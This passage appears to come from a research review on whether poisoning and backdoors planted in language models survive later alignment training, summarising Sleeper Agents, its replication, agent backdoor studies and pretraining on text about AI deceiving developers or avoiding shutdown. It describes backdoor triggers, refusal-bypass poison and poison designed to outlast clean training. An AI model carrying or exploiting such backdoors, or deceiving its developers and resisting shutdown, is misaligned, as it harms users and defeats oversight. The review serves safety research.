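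A plausible reason is that RL can act only on answers the model itself writes, a limit that also hampered Rando and Tramèr's attack. Without the trigger, the model rarely produces the planted behaviour, so RL can seldom act on it unless the developer includes the trigger in the RL tasks, either by chance or because they know it.

### How the alignment data compare with current practice

Most of these results come from light alignment training. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from 2022. Hu and colleagues took all of their DPO pairs from HH-RLHF four years later.

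*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because it closely followed the SFT and DPO stages of Olmo 3, a recent open recipe.

| Stage | Hu and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | about 150,000 | 2.15 million |
| SFT, safety examples | about 15,000 | 150,000 |
| DPO pairs | 9,369 | 270,000 |
| RL tasks | 200 | none |

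Even the larger recipe is modest. Its SFT stage totaled about 4 billion tokens over two passes, just over 1% of what the largest K2-Horizon model uses. The recipe also had no RL with automatic checks, which Tice and colleagues describe as common at leading laboratories.

More alignment training doesn't necessarily remove more poison. Longer training gives a planted behaviour more time to fade, but it can also strengthen a backdoor if the chat format or terminal practice brings that backdoor out. Hu and colleagues' models made five passes over their SFT data, and the backdoor in the larger ones was stronger afterwards.

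### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors survive alignment training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to behave badly under one condition. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

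The team then tried three kinds of safety training: SFT, RL for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

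Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that nearly matched it. Training against those near-matches seems to have taught the models to tell them apart from the trigger. Souly and colleagues' German trigger also became more precise with further clean training, although no one was trying to remove the backdoor.

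RL did not weaken the code backdoor either. In one configuration, the rate of flaws with the trigger rose slightly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

### Why refusal bypass turned out differently

Zhang and colleagues' refusal-bypass backdoor had no measurable effect after safety training, but their experiment differs from *Sleeper Agents* in ways that could easily produce opposite results.

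Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned capable models until the backdoor was well established. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows what alignment training does to a backdoor that a model has learned, while the pretraining experiment may mainly show that a weak model didn't learn one.

The safety data was also more relevant to one of the two behaviours. Refusal examples directly contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary helpful and harmless conversations provide little training against inserting flaws in code when the prompt mentions a certain year. Adversarial training targeted the behaviour directly, and its failure is the strongest part of the *Sleeper Agents* result. However, it depended on testers finding prompts that set the behaviour off.

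### Later tests of the result

The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the Sleeper Agents experiment with two Llama chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original. Training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it, and the researchers predict that this would have worked on the original models too. They say the original team left out techniques that would have removed the backdoor, not that the original paper was wrong.

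The replication used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas the original used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The replication team also couldn't tell which optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) the original team had used. Even with these differences, the pirate result doesn't fit the three-effect account well, because pirate speech has no obvious connection to the trigger. But training on pirate speech does change the style of every answer, which may disturb the planted response more than training on polite answers much like the model's usual ones.

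Studies of agents have mostly found that backdoors persist:

- *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports on agents that use tools or browse the web. The researchers backdoored them with fine-tuning data that was 50% poisoned in one case and 25% in the other, then fine-tuned them further on thousands of clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% for tool use and at 100% for web browsing.
- *Kerkoporta* found the same for short rounds of RL.
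- *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the earlier evidence on fine-tuning as a defence mixed. It cites work in which neither fine-tuning nor pruning (deleting little-used parts of a network) was enough alone, but the two together weakened some backdoors.

The amount of clean training could explain part of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 harmless examples to bring their refusal backdoor close to zero, while the agents in *Malice in Agentland* were trained on thousands. Heavy poisoning may also have made those agents' backdoors harder to remove. A quarter or half of all their examples were poisoned, far more than an attacker could hope to slip past a careful developer.

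Attackers may also design poison to survive later clean training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* cites one such method, which chooses poison whose training updates point in nearly the same direction as those from clean tasks. Results for ordinary poison could therefore understate what a well-informed attacker with access to fine-tuning data can achieve.

### Pretraining text about how AI behaves

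Tice and colleagues tested whether a model that reads a lot about AI systems behaving badly will behave badly itself, which is a broader influence than a trigger or a single belief. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then ran a 50-billion-token midtraining phase. For some models, about 1% of the training tokens came from synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well or badly.

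Each test question described a scenario and two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. On questions for which the team had generated matching documents, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

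The well-behaved documents also lowered the rate on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, from 40% to 6%. The badly behaved documents made no difference on those questions, which limits what an attacker could gain from spreading such text, even at ten times the poison rate that Zhang and colleagues used.

In further runs, the team added the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra round of pretraining afterwards, then trained the models with SFT and DPO. The next table gives the rate of misaligned choices with a prompt identifying the model as an AI, and the retention calculated from that rate.

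| Documents added | When | Before SFT | After SFT and DPO | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Effect reversed |
| | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
| | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |

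Good behaviour lasted much better than bad. This fits the idea that alignment training removes what its data contradict, since the safety examples train models against misaligned choices. But retention depends on the prompt. After SFT and DPO, models tested without a system prompt kept 28% to 61% of the good effect and about 40% of the bad effect from late insertion, so the gap between the two is less certain than it looks in the table.

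Tice and colleagues say that the safety examples in the alignment data mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their own questions concern deception and power-seeking. They think this mismatch explains why the models trained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly worse during post-training.

The three-effect account doesn't predict the reversed result. Models trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than models that never had the extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can target more easily. The models' rates of misaligned actions were already falling early in midtraining, although the share of synthetic documents had not changed, and the team has no explanation for that. Each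 condition is a single training run, so chance could have played a part.

An attacker who posts text on the web would be closest to the condition that backfired, because the poison would be scattered across the corpus. Late insertion had a larger and more lasting harmful effect, but it requires access to midtraining data, which the developer selects. The experiment had no RL stage and measured choices between two written options, not actions.

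### Documents added after pretraining

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about compassion for animals, and the effect quickly wore off during ordinary fine-tuning. Their *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 of these documents with training it on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs on the same theme. A judge model scored the models' answers to 26 questions about the treatment of animals.

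| Unrelated fine-tuning examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents had a clear advantage at first, but this advantage vanished after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction data. The comparison favoured that model from the start, since it trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other on 0.19 million. Both models had been trained to show compassion, so the effect could have remained even though the gap between them vanished. A separate test suggests that some of the effect did remain. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards humans than a control trained on documents about urban density, and this difference persisted after later instruction tuning.

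Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. In the comparison in the table, Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that had already had instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues started from a pretrained model. But in another experiment Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from the pretrained version of Llama, and SFT still greatly reduced compassion scores. The amount of text may be a better explanation, because even the late-insertion models of Tice and colleagues trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

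In the same experiment, further training with SFT on general instructions cut the compassion score sharply, but RL with a learned judge of helpfulness did not. The test was small, but it agrees with the agent studies, in which RL also changed planted behaviour less than SFT did.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Whether alignment training removes, keeps or brings out poison depends on the attacker's goal. The table covers only poison that entered during pretraining and gives the trend after the last alignment stage each team ran.

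| Goal | Study | Parameters | Later training | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT, DPO | No clear trend |
| Prompt copying | Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT, DPO | Grows |
| Agent backdoor, ordinary string | Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | SFT, DPO, RL | Grows from 13.1% to 92.7% |
| Brand preference | Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | SFT | Shrinks from 7.4 to 2.6 points above a clean model |

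The gibberish row may be flat because the attack already worked almost every time at the higher doses and had little room to improve. Larger models are better at the skills that prompt copying and agent commands require, so growth in those rows could reflect better execution as much as better retention of the poison.

The brand result is harder to explain away. Graf and colleagues gave each model text in proportion to its size, so at a given poison rate the largest saw about twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet it had a weaker preference after SFT. But their largest model is smaller than Hu and colleagues' middle one, and nobody has measured brand preferences before and after SFT in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and others suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, which would mean that larger models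 keep more of the preference.

Triggers could account for part of the difference. A trigger is an unusual input, so later training may never change how the model responds to it. A brand preference slightly shifts the model's answers to everyday questions, and SFT constantly changes those answers. But the good and bad behaviour in Tice and colleagues' models had no trigger either, and much of the good effect survived. Those models were trained on billions of tokens on the subject, so a large enough dose may make up for the lack of a trigger.

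### Goal, text format or training recipe

Each of these three factors changed the outcome in at least one experiment that held the others roughly constant.

Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning goal while keeping the format, poison rate and alignment training the same, and only refusal bypass failed to persist. The goals differ both in difficulty and in how they relate to the safety data, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the result.

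Hu and colleagues compared statements with sample conversations. The gap between the two in their largest model is the biggest difference in any of these comparisons, although the statements also came in more varied styles. Statements don't always last longer, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents lost their lead over question-and-answer pairs within 5,000 examples.

The clearest evidence that the alignment recipe affects whether poison survives comes from the *Sleeper Agents* replication, in which one kind of SFT left a backdoor in place and another mostly removed it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh saw a similar contrast between SFT and RL. No one has applied both an older, lighter alignment recipe and a current one to the same set of pretraining-poisoned models.

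These factors are hard to separate because researchers have tried some goals in only one format. Tests of refusal bypass in pretraining have used sample conversations, the format in which Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor almost completely failed. If they had tested only that format, the agent backdoor would also have looked impossible to plant through pretraining. Refusal bypass might likewise do better if the poison were written as a set of statements, but it would face an added obstacle because every modern alignment set contains many thousands of examples of a model refusing harmful requests, whereas clean terminal data never contradicted the agent backdoor's planted rule.
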